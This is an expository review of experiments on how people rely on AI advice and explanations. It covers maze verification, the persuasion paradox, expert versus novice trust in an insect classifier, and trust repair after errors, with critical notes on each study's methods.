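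People have to estimate the first term, the chance that the AI is wrong, and an explanation can distort their estimate. Suppose a fluent explanation makes someone think the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 20%. Checking the drawn path then seems to be worth 2.4 cents but takes 3 cents of effort, so they skip it. This could account for the results on beer reviews and law school questions. More accurate systems also discourage checking, even when people estimate the error rate correctly. If the AI errs on 2% of mazes, a check is worth about one cent, so people may miss a larger share of the errors, though there are far fewer of them.

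### What happened in the mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total, and used some groups in more than one comparison. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main set of mazes without it.

The first study tested difficulty by giving 340 people easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones, where they could check the answer almost at a glance. When the AI's explanation drew the path, overreliance stayed the same on easy mazes and fell on hard ones, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

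They then made the explanation itself harder to use. They listed the path's steps in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it, so people had to trace the route themselves. People who got the list accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn path, on both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory comparison, the list did no better or worse than showing the answer alone, which is evidence against the idea that merely including an explanation makes people accept an answer.

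A small follow-up instead made mistakes obvious by turning the rest of the path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong answer. However, each of them saw only about three wrong answers, and a system that can detect where its path breaks the rules could look for another exit instead of showing the mistake. Still, the result suggests that people don't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

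The other two studies varied the benefit. In one, 114 people worked on hard mazes, and raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In the last study, 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and a maze that also had an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for a written one.

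These results fit the theory well, but mazes were an unusually favorable test of it, because anyone who traced a wrong path to the end was bound to hit a wall. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the explanation highlighted the answer in the passage. They stopped both early because the effects looked small. They thought that lengthening the text from one paragraph to five had not made the task much harder, since people could skim for key words, and many participants said they did. That may be right, but the evidence still comes from the task on which the theory worked.

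### What an explanation lets people verify

Making an explanation easier to check doesn't help if nothing in it would reveal a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiments with reviews and law school questions, make this point in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer.

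Finding a path through a maze may take an exhaustive search, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Computer scientists know many problems of this type. For example, it can take a very long time to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring quickly. For problems like these, an AI can find the solution and a person can check it.

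An explanation can also let people verify one answer but not its opposite. If the question is whether a maze has an exit, a valid path proves that it does, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Even a valid path may not be enough for other questions. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the recommended exit shows that it can be reached but gives no information about the other two. They conjecture that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

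The same explanation format can work for one question and fail for another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, and by then they can judge it without the AI.

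Explanations that list weighted factors or highlight words are mostly like the film review example. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations occasionally expose an obvious mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an AI can also give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so that nothing seems wrong, and a careful person may reject a right answer because the AI reached it for a bad reason. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

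Nobody can verify some answers at the time they are given. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet, which no explanation can include. Checking an answer also requires enough knowledge to recognise a correct one. Everybody knows that a path through a maze can't cross a wall, but fewer people know what a tumour looks like on a scan.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the AI really reached its answer. Many researchers in explainable AI would disagree. Fok and Weld point out that people often find an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that the justification is still useful if others can check it. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking one answer. They accept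 that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at.

Their evidence is a table of 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people and the AI together did not do better than either alone. In five, covering mazes, trivia and other question answering, people could verify the answer and the combination did better. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, also showed an advantage for the combination, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, without an explanation.

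This pattern may be too clean. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published, and it is not always obvious whether an explanation allows verification. They decided that the written arguments for law school questions do not, but a reader who follows a logical argument step by step might disagree.

They also use an example to show that people can catch an AI's errors and still often be wrong. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise use their own. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both score almost perfectly on following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, even though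 Blake is still wrong 45% of the time.

Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether people defer when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, rather than by how each decision turned out. Experience can help people judge when to defer. Photographers who know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow can override it there and leave it on elsewhere. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and focus their checking on the cases it marks as clear. In terms of the inequality, these users have learned when an error is likely enough to justify a check.

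### Written explanations for visual puzzles

None of these explanations came from a modern language model, which can produce a fluent rationale for almost any answer. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such rationales on two very different tasks. The first used visual puzzles from a collection called RAVEN. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern's rules and pick the missing panel from eight options.

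In a first study, 27 people worked on up to 16 puzzles. They gave their own answer to each and could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once people saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. So the AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the reverse. Cohen and colleagues call this the persuasion paradox.

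The rise in confidence is statistically significant but small. Since everyone got an explanation at the third stage, people may have become a little surer simply from looking at a puzzle for a third time. The researchers had told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate. If that held for these puzzles, participants were rejecting a lot of good advice before the third stage and could have scored far more than 49.8% by copying the AI's answers.

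A second study compared displays, with 20 people in each of five conditions and ten puzzles per person. The AI was right on six of the ten. People working alone got 24.6% right. Those shown only the AI's answer got 53.5%, those also shown a heatmap got 55.0%, and those shown a written explanation got 57.0%. The fifth group, which saw the probability the AI assigned to each of the eight options, got 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

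The difference between written explanations and probabilities is larger when right and wrong advice are counted separately. With written explanations, people followed 84.2% of the right advice, but recovered from only 16.2% of the errors. With probabilities they followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. (Unlike relative self-reliance, this measure doesn't require a first answer from each person.)

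Those percentages come from only 80 decisions per condition, made by 20 people who each faced four wrong answers, so the comparison is between 13 recoveries and 30. The decisions are also not independent, because a few people who are good at puzzles can account for many of the recoveries.

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues nevertheless wrote that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors" and that probabilities gave significantly better recovery. But their test of recovery compared six groups at once, so it could not show that these two displays differ. One of the six "groups" was a calculated policy, described below, that reused answers from the people who saw probabilities. They also printed the same test statistic, 50.55, for recovery and for accuracy. The current version treats the policy as a benchmark and leaves it out of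 the comparisons between groups. The experiment was small, and the difference between the two displays is only suggestive.

The two conditions also differed in more than the display. The answers and written explanations in one condition came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model that is now several generations old. The probabilities in the other came from DCNet, an image network that takes in the panels and scores the eight options. The researchers selected the puzzles for each condition separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones from each model. People in the two groups may therefore have faced different puzzles and different kinds of mistake, and Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot regardless of the display. The list of probabilities also gave people a second choice to try if they doubted the AI's first, which a rationale for one answer does not.

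Even so, the maze results give reason to expect written explanations to work poorly here. A reader has to turn a description such as "the shapes rotate from left to right" back into an image and compare it with the grid, much as people given a list of steps had to trace them through the maze. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument, citing memory research suggesting that translating words into spatial patterns uses up the capacity people need for the puzzle itself. People who solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone also have little to check an explanation against.

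The calculated policy shows how much information the probabilities contained. It accepted the AI's top answer if that answer was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the second choice, and otherwise used the answer of the person who had seen the probabilities. This would have given 69.5% accuracy, nine points more than the same 20 people achieved by deciding for themselves. The whole gain came from accepting more right answers, 114 of the 120 compared with the 91 that people accepted. The policy would have recovered from slightly fewer errors, 25 compared with their 30.

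### Written explanations for logic questions

Written explanations did far better on the second task, a set of law school admission questions. Cohen and colleagues again gave 20 people in each condition ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing more** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
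| **Explanation written by a language model** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **Explanation written by experts** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| **Probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of the AI's correct advice and recovered from more of its errors. Bansal and colleagues had failed to find this combination on the same type of question. These people answered 72.5% of questions correctly, significantly more than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. They still got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong.

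One obvious reason for the difference between the tasks is that a logic question is already in words. A reader can compare a written argument with the passage and see whether it follows, without translating anything. Cohen and colleagues favour this account, and it fits both theories of checking, since checking takes less effort and a flaw in the argument is easier to see.

The details of the explanations may matter just as much. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and as in that experiment they added little. ChatGPT-5 wrote the new ones. The researchers asked it to explain each of the four options in a sentence or two, including how the option related to the argument, and showed people the unedited output. A reader with reasons for and against every option can compare them, even when the AI has recommended the wrong one. This resembles the maze in which Fok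 and Weld would draw a path to each of the three exits. If people did better because they could compare options, an explanation that only defends the AI's choice might do much worse, even on a logic question, but the researchers did not test that version.

The probabilities were also a less useful alternative to explanations than they had been for the puzzles. DCNet had often spread its probabilities over several panels, and that spread was a reasonable guide to whether its answer was right. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each option. Its stated confidence in its choice was usually close to certainty whether the choice was right or wrong, so it could not help people spot errors. The experiments therefore do not show that people generally use probabilities well for pictures and badly for words.

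Another reason for caution is that each condition had 20 people, so a few unusually able readers could have lifted the best group. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic, 22.30, for two different measures, recovery and accuracy, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. The accuracy result is more secure than the claim about recovery because separate comparisons between pairs of groups support it and the advantage is large. The study shows that people with written explanations did better than the AI, but nobody answered the questions without the AI, so the study did not directly measure how well similar people would do alone.

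Cohen and colleagues also conclude that trust, confidence and perceived clarity are poor guides to performance. Their staged study supports this for confidence, but the ratings in the two larger experiments point the other way. People gave the highest ratings for clarity and trust to probabilities on the puzzles and to the language model's explanations on the logic questions, and they were also most accurate with those displays. The differences in trust were not significant, but neither experiment gives any sign that people preferred displays with which they were less accurate.

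### Explanations that point to evidence

Outside puzzles, an explanation can make checking easier by showing people where to look. This is hard to do by highlighting separate words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of an AI that compares a claim with evidence and highlights "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These highlights don't show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. A highlight that links the two passages shows the match, so the reader can confirm or dispute it.

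A trivia tournament offers some evidence that explanations help when they point to specific clues. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced players, who formed teams and chose two AI teammates for each round from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw each AI teammate's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then settled on a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

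Someone who knows the subject can easily check a clue. If the question mentions a date or a line from a poem, a player can ask whether the proposed answer fits. The confidence scores were much less useful. When the team and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. The explanations came from AI systems that different people had built in different ways, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other respects too.

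Agreement between teammates also interfered with checking. When a team started with a wrong answer and one of its two AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, the team did not adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. In terms of the inequality, the team saw little reason to check further once an AI had agreed with it.

Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were signs that an AI's answer was right, but players did not always respond to them. Players put more trust in explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, though an AI can easily include both when its answer is wrong.

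## Insect experts and novices using the same classifier

An answer that seems sensible to a novice may look absurd to an expert. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied how this difference affects trust over time by showing the same insect classifier to people who had and had not studied entomology.

The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed the answers of 111. The experts were students and practitioners with at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The novices were students who knew little or nothing about insects, most of them in computing. Everyone worked through 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph came with a name and a blue overlay, presented as a classifier's answer and the regions that led to it. There was no classifier. An entomologist on the research team wrote the names and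 drew the overlays, marking the parts she would have used herself. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some animals, such as a desert tarantula, were easy to recognise, so novices could catch some of the errors.

For each photograph, participants rated whether the overlay suited the name and how confident they were that the name was correct. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. They made no decisions that depended on the system, and the procedure did not reveal which names were correct. Half of each group saw all the correctly named photographs first, and the other half saw all the incorrectly named ones first.

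### How trust moved in the four groups

| Group | People | Trust over the 40 photographs | Estimate of the system's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts, correct names first** | 28 | Started high and fell as errors appeared | Higher than the other experts' |
| **Experts, errors first** | 27 | Started low and rose only slightly | Lower than the other experts' |
| **Novices, correct names first** | 28 | No significant difference from the other novices | Too high |
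| **Novices, errors first** | 28 | No significant difference from the other novices | Too high |

Experts who saw the errors first had significantly lower average trust than each of the other three groups. Only eight of these 27 experts described a rise in trust, although the last 19 names were all correct. Eleven said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous". Experts who saw the correct names first changed their ratings the most, and 21 of the 28 said afterwards that their trust had fallen.

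Some of the difference between the two groups of experts would have appeared even without a lasting first impression, for example if every expert had recognised every error and always trusted the system exactly as much as its record so far deserved.

| Photographs seen | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record with correct names first** | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 47.5% |
| **Record with errors first** | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 47.5% |

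The classifier's record, averaged over the eight times participants rated their trust, is 80% in the first order and 17% in the second, so a perfectly fair observer's average trust would differ greatly between the two orders. But that observer's trust would rise about as far in one order as it fell in the other, while the experts' trust fell a long way and rose very little.

The estimates of accuracy are the clearest evidence of a lasting effect, because participants gave them after everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Experts who had seen the correct names first still gave significantly higher estimates. But on a trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order was just short of significance (*p* = 0.055), while novices reported much more trust than experts. First impressions probably had a lasting effect on the experts, but the difference in average trust exaggerates its size.

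### Recognising an error

An error can lower someone's trust only if they recognise it. Suppose a user notices a share *r* of a system's errors and assumes that everything else is right. If the system's accuracy is *p*, its apparent accuracy is 1 − *r*(1 − *p*). An expert who notices all 21 errors in 40 photographs sees the true accuracy of 47.5%. A novice who notices a third of them sees only seven errors, so the system appears to be 82.5% accurate.

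The order also matters less to this novice. Even if all the errors come first, the novice notices only seven in the first 21 photographs, so the system seems right two-thirds of the time from the start. The figure of one-third is invented, but this reasoning could explain why the novices trusted the system too much and why the order made no significant difference to them. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could judge the errors might react as the experts did.

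The highlighted regions did little to give novices the knowledge they lacked. An overlay on a butterfly's wing shows where an entomologist would look, but a novice also needs to know what the wing of the named species looks like. The labelled pictures in the leaf experiment provided that kind of information, so people who couldn't name a leaf could still reject a wrong name.

### Limits of the insect experiment

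The entomologist marked the regions that she would have used herself, so the highlighting was equally sensible whether the name was right or wrong. A real classifier might highlight the background, so the results apply only to novices whose explanations contain no such warning. No group saw the names without highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether the highlighting raised the novices' trust.

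Grouping the errors made the effect of order easier to detect, but it also made the system very unusual. If the 40 names had come in random order, the chance of getting all the errors first would have been about one in 131 billion. The two orders are more like a system that suddenly breaks and one that someone has just repaired. That makes it unclear how much trust was appropriate at the end. The system's whole record justified trusting it about half the time, but its recent record justified almost no trust if the errors came last and almost complete trust if they came first.

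The experts' distrust is hard to criticise because the classifier was wrong more than half the time. One expert wrote that "my distrust was the appropriate response". A bad first impression would do more harm if it put experts off a system that was right 90% of the time, but Nourani and colleagues did not test such a system.

The two groups may also have differed in ways other than their knowledge of insects. For example, computing students might trust a classifier more than entomologists do for reasons unrelated to the photographs.

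Later papers sometimes cite this experiment for claims it can't support. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites it, along with other work, for the claim that experts tend to underrely on advice and novices tend to overrely. But Nourani and colleagues measured trust, and their participants had no advice to follow or reject.

### When a good first impression leads to mistakes

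A later experiment complicates the case for showing people a system's successes first, which the insect experiment might seem to support because its experts adjusted their trust as the errors appeared. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had 30 cooking videos and a tool that searched them for actions, objects and places. The tool was a real model that recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

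Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 began with rules that the tool was good at checking, and 53 began with rules that exposed its weaknesses. About half of each group also got explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer, what the tool had detected in them and its confidence.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave significantly more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first, but they had a more accurate idea of what it did well. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool detected the things it was good at. The researchers think these students relied more on watching the videos themselves.

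The order affected these students even though they had no special training. This fits the idea that what matters is the ability to recognise errors, because anyone can see from a video whether someone is cutting a carrot. But actions the tool had missed were hard to find, because students had to search the long list of videos it had marked as not matching. The researchers suspect this is why the order made no significant difference to how well students judged the tool's weaknesses.

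The researchers had expected explanations to reduce the effect of first impressions, but found no sign of this. Explanations did not reduce mistakes either, although students who had them needed fewer searches. At the end, the students predicted how the tool would classify a set of video frames. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those with explanations were significantly more confident.

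### Overrating one's own ability

How much people think they know can also affect their reliance on AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people recruited online, who answered logic questions first alone and then with an AI's advice. After a batch of six questions, four of which the AI got right, participants estimated how many they had got right with its help. The researchers then compared these estimates with the real scores.

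| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final accuracy** | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| **Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing** | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer less often and missed much more of its correct advice. They were no better at resisting its wrong advice, although that measure is based on at most two decisions per person.

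He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to underreliance, but the way they formed the groups makes this less certain. Suppose two people both think they got four questions right. One accepts good advice and gets five right, so the researchers count this person as underestimating. The other rejects the same advice, gets three right and counts as overestimating. They rated themselves equally, but their reliance on the AI put them in different groups. Some of the pattern in the table would therefore appear even if self-confidence had no effect on reliance.

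The researchers also tested a four-question tutorial that showed people the correct answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. Afterwards, people who had overestimated themselves were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, though these gains did not meet the study's stricter threshold for significance. People who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse, with accuracy falling from 73% to 55%.

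He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made this second group feel superior to the AI. But chance probably also contributed. People who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky and tend to do worse on the next six, while those who score lower than expected tend to improve. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on performance in the second batch. Highlighting the passages that mattered most to the AI's answer made no significant difference to reliance either.

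### Experts and lay users since 2025

Recent experiments show why a professional background is a poor substitute for measuring whether someone can recognise errors. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than ability. GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers chose the examples so that its advice was right 80% of the time.

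| | Tutors | Lay users |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy without AI** | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| **Accuracy with advice** | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| **Wrong on the examples the AI got wrong, without seeing its advice** | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| **Wrong on the same kind of examples, with its advice** | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Wrong advice misled the tutors less than the lay users. But the tutors also rejected more correct advice, so they gained less than one percentage point from the AI. Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no better than the lay users at this task without the AI. Their average age was 22, and everyone had just completed the same short training on effective praise. The tutors seem to have relied less on the AI without being better at telling when it was wrong.

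When GPT-4 gave written reasons for its advice, participants followed more of both its right and wrong advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting parts of the praise had no significant effect on overreliance.

In some tasks, experts have no errors to recognise. In Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay users chose where to send police patrols. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes, picked a place on a map, saw an AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also got an explanation in words, pictures or both.

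No type of explanation made trust more appropriate for either group. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the lay users in about three. Officers who saw words and pictures together rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but did not make better decisions. With only 12 officers across four conditions, this difference in trust could easily be due to chance.

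The more serious problem is that there were no real crimes to predict. Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which places would count as correct, because nobody can prove where a patrol should have gone. Police experience therefore could not reliably help an officer spot a bad recommendation. Half of the officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation, while 12 lay users said they followed the AI when an explanation was hard to understand. But expertise did not simply make people sceptical, since the officers had started out more willing to trust predictive policing, with an average of 7.2 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for the lay users.

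In the trivia tournament, experts found out whether their AI teammates were right and could mute one to stop it from answering one type of question by itself. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. Generally, though, Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on this type of question by muting than they would have with their AI teammates active. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily and missed out on the AIs' correct answers.

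Players who muted an AI still saw its suggestions on questions that the team answered together. On those questions, teams missed correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Stronger teams were particularly likely to keep a wrong first answer when one of the AIs suggested the same answer. The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds, which suggests that practice helped.

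### Learning the subject from the advice

Schemmer and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test whether novices could learn enough from an AI's explanations to recognise its errors. Participants had to tell apart four species of black bird, including the American crow and the boat-tailed grackle. They took a test of eight pictures, classified 16 birds with an AI that was right on half of them, and then took another test. For each of the 16 birds, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

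Half the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw pictures of the species it had named and the most similar pictures from another species. Nobody got feedback during the task, but all these pictures had correct labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI's answer was wrong.

Both groups began with slightly more than four correct answers out of eight, when guessing would have given two. Those who saw example pictures gained an average of 0.63 correct answers, while the others lost 0.19. The gain was small but significant, and it came after only 16 birds.

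It is less clear that this learning made their reliance more appropriate. Relative self-reliance averaged 75% with example pictures and 65% without them, and relative AI reliance averaged 66% with them and 58% without, but neither difference was significant.

Across both groups, people who learned more were better at rejecting wrong advice, as were those who knew more at the start. But when the researchers analysed the groups separately, the link between learning and rejecting wrong advice was significant only among people who had not seen example pictures, and that group had learned nothing on average. Among people who had seen the pictures, those who learned more also accepted more correct advice (*p* = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people may need to learn a certain amount before the learning helps them recognise good advice.

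## Advice on prison sentences over twenty cases

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues used a more ordinary run of cases than the one in the insect experiment. Participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*: for each case, participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Each of the four groups had an AI with either high or low accuracy and either human-like or abstract explanations.

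The researchers compared what people reported about their trust with what they did with the advice. When the answer is a number, reliance can be a matter of degree. The usual score is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first says 24 months, sees advice of 40 and settles on 32 has moved half of the way, and scores 0.5.

Accuracy had the clearest effect. Both trust and reliance were significantly higher with the accurate AI. Over the 20 cases, trust in the accurate AI rose and reliance did not decline. A replication gave similar results.

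The style of explanation mattered only when the AI was accurate. In the 2023 paper, human-like explanations made no overall difference to trust but raised it for the accurate AI. In the 2024 paper, Kahr and colleagues found that these explanations increased reliance on the accurate AI but not on the inaccurate one. Perhaps a human-like explanation makes advice more convincing when the advice already looks sensible. Someone who has just settled on two years can compare the advice with that figure, and may dismiss a recommendation of fifteen years whatever explanation comes with it.

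That is better than an explanation that persuades people to follow bad advice. But each participant got advice from an AI with only one level of accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether human-like explanations helped anyone pick out the accurate AI's worst estimates. Every group also got some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show what people would have done with the estimates alone.

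### Why trust can rise while reliance stays level

How much people rely on an AI's advice in a given case depends on how good they think their own estimate is, as well as on how much they trust the system. Suppose the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low. If *h* is the person's typical error and *a* is the AI's, the most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the advice a weight of *h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²).

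Suppose a participant starts out believing that their own estimates miss by 20 months and the AI's by 16. The best weight on the AI's advice is then 0.61. After twenty cases, the participant trusts the AI more and expects it to miss by only 12 months, but also feels more practised and expects their own estimates to miss by 15. The best weight is still 0.61. These numbers are invented, and people don't do this calculation in their heads, but the example shows that someone whose reliance stays level may still have learned.

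Constant reliance over the 20 cases is harder to justify when the AI is inaccurate, since users have 20 chances to learn to ignore it. Participants did rely on the inaccurate AI less overall, perhaps because they adjusted within the first few cases or judged each piece of advice on its merits.

Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier cases predicted both trust and reliance in later ones, and that earlier reliance predicted later trust. This fits the loop Lee and See described, but it is weaker evidence that trust and reliance affect each other, because a trusting person may simply give high ratings in case after case.

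### Trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, turned this loop into a statistical model called a hidden Markov model. They treat trust as a state that nobody can observe directly and that may change after every decision. They use people's choices to estimate how likely a person is to start in each state, to move to another state after a given experience, and to accept advice while in each state.

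To fit the model, the researchers had 245 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 20 cases, and the AI was right on 15 of them. After every case, people learned whether they had been correct. They earned 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

A version with three trust states fitted best. It predicted people's choices better than standard machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of accepting the advice. Feedback affected reliance both directly and by changing the trust state, while the size of the penalty affected it mostly through trust. Trust was more stable when mistakes carried larger penalties.

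Another reason trust and reliance can differ in the model is that people who lose some trust may still accept much of the advice. Suppose people accept 90% of the advice in the high-trust state and 60% in the middle one, and an error moves 30% of the high-trust people to the middle. Their group's average acceptance falls only from 90% to 81%, and most of those who now trust the AI less will still accept its next answer.

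Li and colleagues infer trust from people's choices to accept or reject the AI's advice, though, not from anything they said about the AI. Habit or mood could carry over from one case to the next in much the same way as trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that research on repeated interaction has not settled where the differences between people arise. Two users may learn different things from the same error, or learn the same thing and act on it differently.

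### One error, early or late

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) next studied how a single error affects trust in a system that otherwise performs well. They gave 208 people 14 legal cases, again asking for an estimate before and after the advice, and varied whether the error came early or late.

| | Early error | Late error |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust after the error** | Fell significantly | Fell significantly, but less drastically |
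| **Reliance after the error** | Fell significantly | No significant fall |
| **Recovery** | Trust and reliance both recovered | Trust recovered, more quickly than after an early error |

The researchers think that people build up trust while a system performs well, and that this makes them more tolerant of a later mistake. This is plausible, but a fair observer would also react more strongly to an early error, because it lowers the system's record more. If the third answer is the first wrong one, the record drops from 100% to 67%, compared with 91% if the eleventh is. A stronger reaction to the early error is therefore not necessarily a bias. It would become one if people still held the error against the system after a long run of good advice. Some of the insect experts did so after a much longer run of errors, but here trust came back quickly.

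People may also judge an error more harshly because an AI made it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers respond mainly to how well a forecast performs. But when forecasts were poor, managers made larger adjustments to AI forecasts than to forecasts from a traditional model with identical performance.

### Apologies, denials and announced updates

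Good performance may not be enough to restore trust after a worse run of errors. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether a message could help. They recruited 300 people, half to classify shapes and half to classify animals, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten.

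Half of the items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. The others were shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Tenectus", or obscure animals such as the perentie, an Australian lizard. Participants got no feedback. They judged the AI's answer correctly 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90% for familiar animals, but only about half the time for unfamiliar items.

Many participants used the familiar items to test the AI. If it had just named a familiar item correctly, their odds of agreeing with it on the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise agree half the time would then agree 62% of the time. Pareek and colleagues point out that this test works only if the AI is about as accurate on unfamiliar items as on familiar ones.

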